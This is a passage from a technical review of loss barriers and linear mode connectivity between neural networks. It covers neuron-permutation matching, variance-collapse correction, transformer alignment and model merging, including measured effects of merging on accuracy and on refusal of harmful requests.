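Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues tested MultiBERT, a set of text-classifying language models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps on five tasks. On two of them, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. It was therefore the least stable starting point, even though it led to the best accuracy after fine-tuning (91% on QNLI, against 84% from the first checkpoint).

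The same trend appeared in OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, when it was fine-tuned on school maths problems. Checkpoints from later in pretraining, which ran to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), gave higher barriers. There is also a hint of this trend in image transformers, where a model with additional training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it.

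Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. As support, they cite the last MultiBERT checkpoint's lower accuracy on QNLI and RTE before any fine-tuning. But both tasks have only two possible answers, and all three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54%, about what guessing would give, so these differences are weak evidence of overfitting. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs.

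The distance between two fine-tuned models does not reliably predict the barrier between them either. In the ResNet experiments, networks that ended further apart had higher barriers, but the relationship was weak or absent for BERT and image transformers. Kwok and colleagues say the same of fine-tuned language models in general, although their OLMo results show a clear correlation, much like the one for ResNet-20. A weak correlation is compatible with the barrier's upper bound, κD²/8, which depends on curvature as well as distance.

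These barriers lie between two fine-tuned copies and are measured on the new task. For a safe update, the straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one matters more, as does performance on whatever the update was supposed to preserve.

### From lines to whole regions

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested the convex hull of many networks, which is the region between them. It contains every weighted average of the networks whose coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one. The hull of two networks is a line segment, and the hull of three is a triangle.

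The procedure extends instability analysis. Yunis trained one network to a split point, made many copies, trained each on a different data order, and tested random mixes of the trained copies. The networks were a ResNet-20 and a LeNet-5 (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, and a network with sine functions between its layers that reproduced a recording of Bach.

When the networks split early enough in training, the hull contained high loss, as expected. When they split late enough, though still long before training had converged, nearly every random mix had a lower training loss than the nearest trained networks. Other kinds of random steps away from the trained networks almost always increased the loss, so the area was not flat in every direction. Accuracy was also higher inside the hull than at its corners.

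The hull of P trained copies also spread out over P − 1 dimensions, the most that P points can span. For LeNet-5, the number of dimensions showed no sign of levelling off even with more than 300 copies.

Two features of the set-up limit what we can conclude from this. With hundreds of networks, a typical random mix gives each a small share, so most samples probably lie near the middle of the hull and cover its edges less well. Yunis also kept the learning rate constant, which keeps training jittering around low points instead of settling. Averaging would cancel some of the jitter, which may be part of the reason the middle did better than the corners.

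Measures of convexity did not change at the split point, although they should have if training entered a convex region there, so local convexity is not a useful signal of when to split. The Hessian had slightly negative curvature in some direction almost throughout training, with no visible shift when the low-loss hull appeared. Yunis also compared pairs of alternative next steps from the same weights. The loss between them was nearly always convex from early on, typically before copies began to end in a shared hull.

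The networks at the corners of a hull made different mistakes. The share of training images that all of them classified correctly was well below their average accuracy, and the share that networks from several separate hulls all classified correctly was lower still. But this share naturally falls as more networks are compared. If ten networks were each 95% accurate and erred independently, all ten would be right on only about 60% of images. The measure is good evidence that a hull contains more than one function, but it exaggerates how much any two of the networks differ.

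### Proposed explanations

Singh and colleagues picture training as a walk down a foggy mountainside with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who separate near the top can end up on opposite sides of a high ridge. If they separate lower down, they are already on the same side of that ridge, and only a small ridge can come between them.

Barriers, or regions of higher error between networks, form during training and not just at its end. Researchers split ResNet-20 runs after 0, 1, 2 and 15 epochs (passes over the data) and measured error along the straight line between the copies throughout training. Copies that split at the start had a wide barrier between them throughout. Copies that split after one or two epochs had no barrier at first, but a lower one appeared within 10 to 20 epochs and remained. Copies that split after 15 epochs had only a small barrier.

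When the copies split early, the angle between them was also wider, and the direction from one to the other settled sooner. Singh and colleagues take both findings as support for the ridge picture. But with a lower learning rate, the direction settled even sooner while the angles became smaller, so a quickly settled direction is not by itself evidence of a high ridge. The ridge picture adequately describes where barriers form but does not explain why the loss has ridges at those heights.

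*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* examines why training stays in one place when low-loss paths lead elsewhere, and proposes that a combination of noise and curvature keeps it there. The loss can be pictured as a valley with a level floor and walls that get steeper further along the valley. Noise from random batches repeatedly pushes the network a little way up the walls, and steeper walls push it back harder. In a simple model, the average effect is a force towards the wider part of the valley, as if the loss had an extra term proportional to T ln g, where g is the curvature of the walls and T is the strength of the noise. T grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

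The experiments used Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on CIFAR-10. Curvature rose sharply in the middle of low-loss curves between independently trained networks. Networks placed partway along a curve and trained further moved back towards the nearer end, in one stretch even though the loss was higher there. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the model predicts. Updates in these runs were restricted to the curve because ordinary training left it. Curvature also rose between copies that split late enough to have no loss barrier. Training therefore may not drift freely from one copy to the other even when no loss barrier separates them.

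Yunis looks for the cause of these low-loss paths in the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, described by its singular vectors. Trained image, speech and language networks depend mostly on the strongest patterns, since removing the weaker half from nearly every matrix barely changed their loss. The strongest patterns also settle first during training. Copies of a network that split after this point would share them, so averaging the copies would preserve these patterns and dilute mostly the weaker ones.

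The measurements fit this account. Linearly connected copies shared their strongest patterns, but copies from separately started runs did not, even when they split at the same time and saw the data in the same order afterward. Random disturbances during training raised the barrier as they destroyed the shared patterns. But such disturbances also change much else in a network, so this does not prove that losing the patterns causes the barrier. Yunis does not consider the question fully answered.

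Finding the split point still requires training copies to the end, because none of these accounts can be used to predict it. Singh and colleagues list finding an early geometric sign of the final barrier as an open problem. It is also unclear why more pretraining should make some language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues describe a case that conflicts with their own findings, in which a student network starts very close to a randomly initialised teacher and learns to imitate it. The student moves far away in weight space but stays linearly connected to the teacher.

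## Removing barriers by matching neurons

Part of the barrier between networks trained from different random weights arises because each network stores its neurons in an arbitrary order. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's leaves its outputs unchanged and can lower the barrier, sometimes to zero. These experiments measured barriers in loss or accuracy on the task being learned, not in refusal of harmful requests.

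### A barrier between two copies of one function

A network with one input, x, and two hidden ReLU neurons can compute |x|. The first neuron has an input weight of 1, so it outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The second has an input weight of −1, so it outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Both have an output weight of 1, so the network outputs their sum.

Swapping the neurons changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The output weights stay the same, and the network still computes |x|. Interpolating between the two versions gives input weights of 1 − 2α and −(1 − 2α), so the interpolated network computes |1 − 2α| · |x|. At α = 0.25, its output is half of |x|. At the midpoint, α = 0.5, both input weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every x.

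The swapped network behaves identically to the original, although it is about 2.8 away in weight space. The average of the two networks is useless, even though it is only half as far from the original. The size of an update therefore does not reliably predict how much it changes behaviour.

The neurons in every hidden layer of a larger network can be reordered in the same way. If P is a permutation matrix, replacing the incoming weights W₁ with PW₁, the biases b with Pb and the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged. A layer of m neurons has m! possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent versions at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. Random starting weights make all these orders equally likely, so two training runs almost never end with the same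 one.

### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that neuron order accounts for essentially the whole barrier. Their informal version says that most solutions found by gradient descent can have their neurons reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version adds that the network must be wide enough. If the conjecture is true, the many separate basins that training reaches are reordered copies of a single basin.

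Trying every order is impossible, so Entezari and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. They trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between random reorderings of a single trained network. The two kinds of barrier were similar across designs, widths, depths and datasets. Ainsworth and colleagues object that they would also be similar if no reordering removed the barriers between independent solutions. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture for wide networks with one hidden layer, but only at their random starting weights. Stronger evidence required a method for finding reorderings that lower the barrier.

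### Three ways to match neurons

*Git Re-Basin* compares three such methods. Activation matching runs the same examples through both networks and records each neuron's outputs. In each layer, it then pairs the neurons one to one to minimize the total squared difference between paired outputs. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and fast algorithms can solve it exactly. The problem can be solved separately for each layer.

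Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the reordering of network B that brings it closest to network A in weight space. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next, so the layers cannot be solved separately. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best answer is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, which means that no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They use an approximate method instead:

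1. Start with B's neurons in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. Score each possible pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding up the products.
3. Find the pairing with the highest total score and reorder B's layer to match.
4. Continue through the layers in random order until nothing changes.

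In the |x| example, pairing neurons in the same position gives a score of (1 × −1) + (1 × 1) = 0, and pairing them crosswise gives (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2. The method therefore undoes the swap.

Every change brings the networks closer together, and the neurons can be ordered in finitely many ways, so the method always stops, though not necessarily at the best order. It took 3 seconds for a small digit classifier and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. Repeated passes are essential. On ImageNet, the average of two matched ResNet-50 networks was about 7% accurate when the method stopped after one pass and 51% accurate when it ran to the end.

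Learned matching directly searches for the reordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint. It keeps an adjustable copy of B's weights. At each step it finds the true reordering of B nearest to this copy, averages that reordering with A and computes the loss. It then applies the gradient to the adjustable copy, as if the rounding had not happened. Learned matching gave the lowest barriers of the three methods, by a fairly small margin, and was by far the slowest.

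All three methods removed the barrier between small digit classifiers. Weight matching also gave the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than standard. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues list other cases where matching fails, including networks early in training, digit classifiers trained with unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings of its neurons. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks after matching. It suggests that training with a large learning rate reaches solutions that differ by more than the order of their neurons.

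### Why averaged networks lose their signal

Some of the remaining barrier has a simpler cause, which Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, call variance collapse. A neuron is useful because its value varies from one input to another. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two matched first-layer neurons before the nonlinear function, each with variance V, and let ρ be their correlation across inputs. In the average network, the neuron's value is ½(X₁ + X₂), and its variance is

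¼(V + V + 2ρV) = ½(1 + ρ)V.

If the two neurons were identical, ρ would be 1 and no variance would be lost. Jordan and colleagues typically found correlations of about 0.4 between matched neurons, which leaves 70% of the variance. In the unmatched |x| example, the two values are x and −x, so ρ is −1 and the variance is zero.

The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the loss of variance builds up with depth. If each layer kept 70% of the variance, ten layers would leave about 3%. In the averages of matched VGG and ResNet-50 networks, variance in the last layers fell by more than a factor of ten. In a 35-layer digit classifier, it was almost zero, so the last layers gave nearly the same output for every input.

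The correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each channel (the convolutional equivalent of a neuron) in the mixed network. It sets the channel's mean to (1 − α) times the first network's mean plus α times the second's, and does the same for the standard deviation. About 5,000 training examples are enough to estimate the adjustments, which can then be absorbed into the weights. The table shows the accuracy of the average of the matched networks with and without this correction.

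| Networks and data | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

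The ResNet-18 networks at the ends of the CIFAR-10 line scored 95.5%, so hardly any barrier remains there. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the averaged network is still 20.1 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints, and doubling the width reduces the gap to 12.9 points. The 51% that Ainsworth and colleagues got for the same design already included a related correction, recalculating the batch normalisation statistics.

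The type of normalisation also explains an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Singh and Jaggi (2020) used a strong matching method on standard ResNets and still had a barrier of 16 points, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which applies a fixed scale and shift after training, so the loss of variance accumulates. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced it with layer normalisation, which rescales the values for every input and so partly restores the variance. ResNet-20 was less accurate with layer normalisation, scoring 92.4% compared with 93.6% with batch normalisation.

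However, REPAIR weakens the link to the conjecture, because a low loss after correction is not evidence that the uncorrected line is low-loss. The corrected networks have different weights from the uncorrected mixes, so they lie off the straight line. Because the correction vanishes at both ends, they trace a curve from one network to the other. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer strictly linear interpolation, though this matters little for merging models.

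### Transformers and mixture-of-experts models

Aligning transformers takes more than reordering neurons, because their weights can change in more ways without affecting the output. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Between layers, a normalisation step called RMSNorm rescales the vector to a standard length, whatever its direction. Rotating or reflecting the whole stream therefore leaves the outputs unchanged, as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to compensate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to align independently trained models. The method also covers models with layer normalisation, since they can be rewritten to use RMSNorm.

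Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, has several heads working in parallel. Their outputs are added together, so their order doesn't matter. Within a head, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Two heads can therefore do the same thing with very different matrices, so Theus and colleagues compare heads by these products rather than by the individual matrices.

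Their version of weight matching solves assignment problems to pair heads and feed-forward neurons, and uses a standard formula to find the best rotation of the residual stream. Learned matching starts from that result. At each step it draws an α between 0.4 and 0.6, mixes the two models with that weight, and adjusts the alignment to reduce the loss of the mix. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

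| Alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The models were small, with six layers of eight heads each. The residual stream had 256 dimensions in the image transformer and 512 in the language model, which implies roughly 3 million and 45 million weights. The remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models still lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third. The straight-line barriers between Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2-style models were of similar size.

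Learned matching hardly changed the order of heads and neurons that weight matching had found, and improved on it mainly through small adjustments to the rotation. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, so the zero-barrier line is partly a result of fitting. But an alignment cannot change what either model computes, so a line found by learned matching is better evidence of similarity than a trained curve. Weight matching reduces the barrier less but involves no fitting to the loss.

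*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) extends matching to layers that contain several small networks, called experts. A gate scores the experts for each input. Dense gating outputs a weighted average of all the experts, while sparse gating uses only the few with the highest scores. Reordering the experts doesn't change the layer's output as long as the gate's weights move with them. Adding the same amount to every expert's score doesn't change it either, because the weights in the average depend only on the differences between scores.

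Tran and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, these are the only symmetries of the gate. The neurons within each expert can also be reordered. The proof is harder for sparse gating, where an expert's output can be arbitrary on inputs it never receives. Two models can thus compute the same function even if their experts' outputs differ on most inputs. Mixing such models could cause errors if the mixed gate sends inputs to experts that were not trained on them, though this is an inference from the theory. In experiments, they report linear mode connectivity after matching for dense and sparse gating, and for designs in which some experts are shared.

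### Do all trained networks share one basin?

Most of the evidence so far concerns two networks at a time. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that this supports only the claim that any two networks can be matched, possibly with a different reordering for each pair. A stronger claim is that each network has one reordering that connects it to all the others at once. A single shared basin and averaging three or more networks both require the stronger claim.

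Sharma and colleagues tested the strong claim with three independently trained networks, A, B and C. They matched A to C and B to C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. If all three networks were in one basin, this barrier should have been about as low as when A and B were matched directly. The barrier was much higher for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, though it fell as the networks got wider. They conjecture that very wide networks would pass the test.

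Merging many networks runs into the same problem. Ainsworth and colleagues' MergeMany method repeatedly reorders one network's neurons to match the average of the others. When they merged five digit classifiers this way, the result had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, but its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with at least 98.5%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the average of unmatched networks usually performs badly, which makes it a poor target for matching. Its method instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes more encouraging work, in which the aligned models had small pairwise barriers and their average had a low loss.

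A good reordering may exist even when matching fails to find it, which makes the conjecture almost impossible to disprove for large networks. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that weight matching failed on VGG-16 networks less than about 80 epochs into training. But the reordering found at the end of training also worked at every earlier stage, cutting the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8%. Weight matching relies on large weights, which take time to develop, and it succeeds sooner in layers near the input.

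Sharma and colleagues also tested the reordering on families of networks, which they made by splitting the training runs of A and B as in instability analysis. If the copies split late enough to stay linearly connected to their siblings, the reordering found for A and B connected the two families. They then pruned A and reordered the pattern of deleted weights to fit B, which trained to full accuracy with only about 7% of its weights. These results suggest that matching reflects a property of a whole basin, which is good evidence for the weak claim.

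Some barriers remain however the neurons are reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks that recognise points in the upper left quarter of a square. One processes the vertical coordinate in its first layer and the horizontal one in its second, and the other does the reverse. The two networks give identical outputs throughout the square, yet none of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier between them. This example doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training is likely to find, but it shows that the conjecture would be false without that restriction.

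Rescaling can even create barriers of unlimited size. In the |x| network, multiply both input weights by 100 and divide both output weights by 100. ReLU neurons scale with their input, so the network still computes |x|. The average of this network and the original has input weights of ±50.5 and output weights of 0.505, so it computes 25.5|x|. Swapping the neurons first barely helps, giving 25|x|, and the error grows with the scaling factor. Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out of their conjecture because gradient descent tends to keep a neuron's input and output weights balanced. That is reasonable for networks trained in similar ways, but if a network's weights were rescaled after training, the scaling must be undone in addition to matching the neurons.

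*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows why reordering neurons can help even where many other symmetries exist. In a linear network, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. Invertible matrices form two groups, those with positive determinants and those with negative determinants, and any continuous path between the groups passes through a matrix that has no inverse. Swapping two neurons flips the sign of the determinant, which moves a solution from one group to the other. All perfect solutions of a linear network with invertible weights are therefore connected once reordering is allowed. The connecting paths may be curved, so this result is weaker than linear mode connectivity.

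Greater width helps lower the barrier, but a moderate increase could raise it. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. The barrier after matching shows double descent, meaning that it rises over some range of widths before falling again. For large widths m, it shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves the upper bound on the barrier. Entezari and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in shallow networks without matching, with the peak near the width needed to fit the training data.

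An alternative to matching neurons after training is to design networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies layers in which some weights are permanently fixed, differently for each neuron. A given feature may then need much larger weights in one neuron than in another. Since training tends to favour small weights, it can assign each feature to the same neuron in every run, and the networks may be linearly connected without matching.

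Making neurons formally different does not always fix their roles. Suppose that one neuron has no connection to a certain pixel, but a neighbouring pixel is always a tenth as bright. The neuron can recover the missing value with a weight of 10 on the neighbour, whereas a neuron connected to the pixel itself would need a weight of about 1. If the two pixels were always equally bright, the two neurons would be practically interchangeable. Whether neurons keep fixed roles therefore depends on the data as well as the design. This supports the idea that arbitrary neuron order causes barriers, but approximate symmetries can remain after the exact ones are removed.

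Reordering has one conspicuous failure: it did not lower the barriers that Kwok and colleagues found between copies with nearly identical starting weights.

Even after a successful match, the loss between two networks does not form a simple bowl. In November 2026, Kiss and colleagues found small gains in accuracy near the ends of the lines between matched networks, and these gains depended on width. For ResNet-20 networks, they averaged 0.05 percentage points at 4 times the standard width and 0.18 at 16 times, but were smaller again at 32 times. For unmatched networks at 16 times the standard width, accuracy fell by 0.07 points. Moving towards a random point at the same distance made no difference to accuracy. Reversing the direction of change for a random half of the weights, which kept each weight's distance from the original the same, also produced no gain.

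The gains therefore depend on moving towards another trained network whose neurons match. They were often larger partway through training. Deleting 95% of a network's weights lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 74.6%, and the gain in these pruned networks was about 1.5 points. Each matched network evidently contains information that can improve the other. But accuracy peaks near both ends of the line and dips in between, whereas a convex basin would have a single best stretch. If test loss follows the same pattern, even well-matched networks share a basin that is only approximately convex.

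## When models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay connected

Two models fine-tuned from the same network inherit its neurons in the same order, so they can often be averaged without matching their neurons first. Most of the experiments on this measured loss or accuracy on the new tasks, and one also measured whether models refused harmful requests.

### A shared basin after pretraining

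In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs, clip art, quick line drawings and chest X-rays. For comparison, they also trained ResNet-50s from random weights on the same images. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, and some points on the line between them performed slightly better than either copy. The networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, which were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random weights.

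As in most of Frankle and colleagues' tests, sharing a random start, and so the same neuron order, was not enough to connect the networks without some shared training. The distance between the networks doesn't explain the result either. On photographs, the fine-tuned copies ended 193 apart and the networks trained from scratch 815 apart. On X-rays, the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, but in both cases there was a barrier only between the networks trained from scratch.

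Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin more strictly than most researchers, as a convex set of weights with three properties:

- The loss at a typical point differs from the set's average loss by at most ε.
- Adding random noise of size δ at the edge of the set raises the loss, on average, to at least 2ε above that average.
- Moving a distance of about δ past the edge, along a line through two points in the set, does the same.

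They estimated ε and δ by extending the line between two fine-tuned copies in both directions. Using test error as the loss, they found an average of 21.1% on photographs, with an ε of 0.38 percentage points and a δ of about 49. The copies were near the edge of the basin, which would explain why points between them can perform better. These estimates describe the basin only along this line.

The photographs, clip art and drawings all show the same 345 kinds of object, so a model trained on one collection could be tested on another. Accuracy rose in the middle of the lines between models fine-tuned on different collections. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that all these models share one basin. But the models were fine-tuned on three versions of one task, so this is little evidence about unrelated tasks.

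*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger model, a language model with 3 billion weights that was fine-tuned as four separate branches and then merged. The paper measured the loss at 21 points along the line between each pair of branches and between each branch and the merged model. The loss barrier was exactly zero on all ten lines.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two likely reasons for such results, the long training that the models share and their large number of weights, but adds that neither guarantees a safe merge. Song and Zheng call the shared start the most important condition for merging. They also note that nobody has fully explained why the basin of a large language model is wide enough for fine-tuning on very different tasks. (Some fine-tuned text classifiers do end in separate basins, as the next section describes.)

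### Which differences language models tolerate

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5-base, a text model with about 220 million weights. The two copies in each pair differed in one respect, and the researchers tested 24 evenly spaced mixes on the line between them. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model.

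| Difference between the copies | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training examples | Connected | Slight dip |
| Random starting values | Connected | Large drop |
| Learning rate or batch size | Connected | Drop in some cases |
| Number of training steps | Connected | Drop, larger for a bigger difference |
| Separate halves of the training data | Connected | Connected |

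For full fine-tuning, "random starting values" means each copy's pretrained weights received a little random noise. The last row shows that two models can be connected without having memorised the same examples.

Qin and colleagues suggest that adapters do worse because they have far fewer trainable weights. Adapters may also do worse because they start from random values, so the neurons in two adapters have no common order. If so, matching the neurons might help. LoRA also adds new weights, but its matrix B normally starts at zero, so every LoRA copy starts at the same point in the full weight space.

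Qin and colleagues found that a modest amount of pretraining was enough to keep fully fine-tuned models connected. They retrained RoBERTa-base, another text model, and fine-tuned pairs of models from checkpoints saved along the way. The drop in accuracy between paired models disappeared for checkpoints beyond 6,250 steps, about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT. They set no numerical threshold for calling two models connected, so their results don't rule out small barriers like the ones Kwok and colleagues found in BERT and OLMo, which grew with longer pretraining.

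### Barriers and interference

When two models have learned different tasks or datasets, the models on the line between them can lose accuracy on one of these in a way that the barrier does not measure. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of T5 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and another copy on ANLI, a different dataset for the same task. From the MNLI model to the ANLI model, accuracy on MNLI fell almost steadily while accuracy on ANLI rose. At no point was accuracy on either dataset well below that of both fine-tuned models. The mixed models got the hardest MNLI examples wrong first and the easy ones last.

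They also paired a model fine-tuned on MNLI with one fine-tuned on SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive. Each model did little better than guessing on the other's task. With more pretraining, both accuracies were high along a longer stretch of the line between the models. After 60,000 steps, no point on the line was poor at both tasks.

Suppose model A scores 90% on task 1 and 50% on task 2, and model B the reverse. If accuracy changes evenly along the line between them, there is no barrier on either task, but the average model scores only 70% on both and would fail an 85% requirement. By contrast, if two models both score 90% on one task and their average scores 60%, there is a barrier, which reordering neurons or sharing more of the training may remove. Those remedies aren't aimed at the first case, where the changes needed for one task dilute or disturb those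 needed for the other. Researchers call the disturbance interference, and it can occur within a single basin.

### Training length

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* shows how large the effect of interference can be. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. At each size they trained five expert models, one each for maths, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety. They found how many steps each expert took to reach its lowest validation loss, saved checkpoints at between a quarter and five times that number, and merged the five experts at each stage.

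Simple averaging counts the five experts equally. The TIES method keeps the largest half of the changes in each task vector, chooses one direction for each weight and discards changes in the opposite direction. The table gives accuracy on school maths problems for the 4-billion-weight model.

| Model | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 61.6% |
| Maths expert at its best validation loss | 78.0% |
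| Simple average, experts trained for 0.25 times the optimum | 64.8% |
| Simple average, at the optimum | 45.6% |
| Simple average, at 5 times the optimum | 20.3% |
| TIES, at the optimum | 54.9% |
| TIES, at 3 times the optimum | 66.7% |

At the optimal duration, the averaged model was worse at maths than the original model. Dilution alone should have left it somewhere between the original and the maths expert, so the other experts must have made it worse. At five times the optimal duration, simple averaging had lost 14 to 23 percentage points across the four domains measured by accuracy.

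Over the same period, the average barrier between pairs of experts rose steadily but stayed below 0.35. A rise of 0.35 in loss is not negligible, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%. Each barrier is also measured from the average of the two experts' losses, so a difference between those losses can add to it. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the experts stayed in the basin of the pretrained model and that interference caused most of the damage. This is plausible, but they measured barriers only along the lines between pairs. The average of five experts does not lie on any of those lines, so low barriers along them don't prove there is none at the five-way average.

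Refusal of harmful requests also depended on the merging method. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the simple average of the 4-billion-weight experts refused 25.5% at the optimum and 6% at five times the optimum. The highest refusal rate of any merge was 68.5%, which TIES reached at three times the optimum. That model still failed to refuse almost a third of the requests, far outside a tolerance of 2%. Pairwise barriers measure loss, so they did not reveal this problem.

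Researchers disagree about whether longer training helps selective methods. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that it hurts them. In its image experiments, experts averaged 90.0% on their own tasks after 2,048 training steps, up from 88.4% after 256. But the merged models were about 3% more accurate when made from less trained experts, whether the experts were merged by TIES, by DARE (which randomly deletes changes and enlarges the rest) or by adding task vectors. In language models, the experts gained 3.7 points between 256 and 2,048 steps, while the merged models lost at least 2.4 points with every method.

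Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger models and their higher LoRA rank (16 instead of 8). They also kept the learning rate constant, which may exaggerate overtraining. For each method they took the best of eight checkpoints, which can make small gains look systematic. The results of both studies support stopping training early for experts that will be merged by simple averaging. For TIES and DARE, the best training duration has to be found by testing.

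### The optimizer's noise

Training settings affect how far apart two copies drift and what they learn along the way. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combine several of these settings into one number, the effective noise scale:

learning rate / [batch size × (1 − momentum)]

Momentum is the fraction of the previous update that carries over into the next one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and a momentum of 0.9, the noise scale is about 0.008. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise scale unchanged. The formula leaves out the randomness that comes from the data itself, so it works only for comparing runs that use the same data and image alterations.

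They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and measured how much more accurate the average of two copies was than a single copy. The gains showed no clear pattern when plotted against learning rate or batch size alone, but they rose to a peak and then fell as the noise scale increased. This explains why a higher learning rate helped with batches of 128 or 256 but hurt with batches of 16, which were already noisy.

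| Setting | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, CIFAR-100 | 0.01: +0.2 points | 0.2: +1.2 points |
| Batch size, CIFAR-100 | 256: almost none | 16: +1.0 point |
| Momentum, CIFAR-100 | Low or none: +0.2 points | 0.9: +1.0 point |
| Weight decay, TinyImageNet | Other values: +0.5 points | 0.0005: +1.2 points |

The networks in the first row were about 75% accurate on their own at either learning rate, so the larger gain was not simply due to better networks. Weight decay had this effect only in networks with normalisation layers, where it stops the weights from growing and so keeps each step large relative to them. It made no difference in a plain network without these layers.

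These gains measure something different from barriers. Two copies trained with very little noise can be nearly identical, so averaging them changes almost nothing. Zhang, Theus and colleagues found that copies trained with more noise had less similar internal features, which leaves more for averaging to combine. A small gain is therefore not evidence that a merge is unsafe. The difference between gains and barriers also resolves an apparent conflict with earlier work, in which a lower learning rate reduced the barriers between networks trained from scratch.

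Zhang, Theus and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer on satellite photographs at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The gain from averaging was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest, but the individual models were worst at that rate, and the best averaged models came from a rate of 0.00003.

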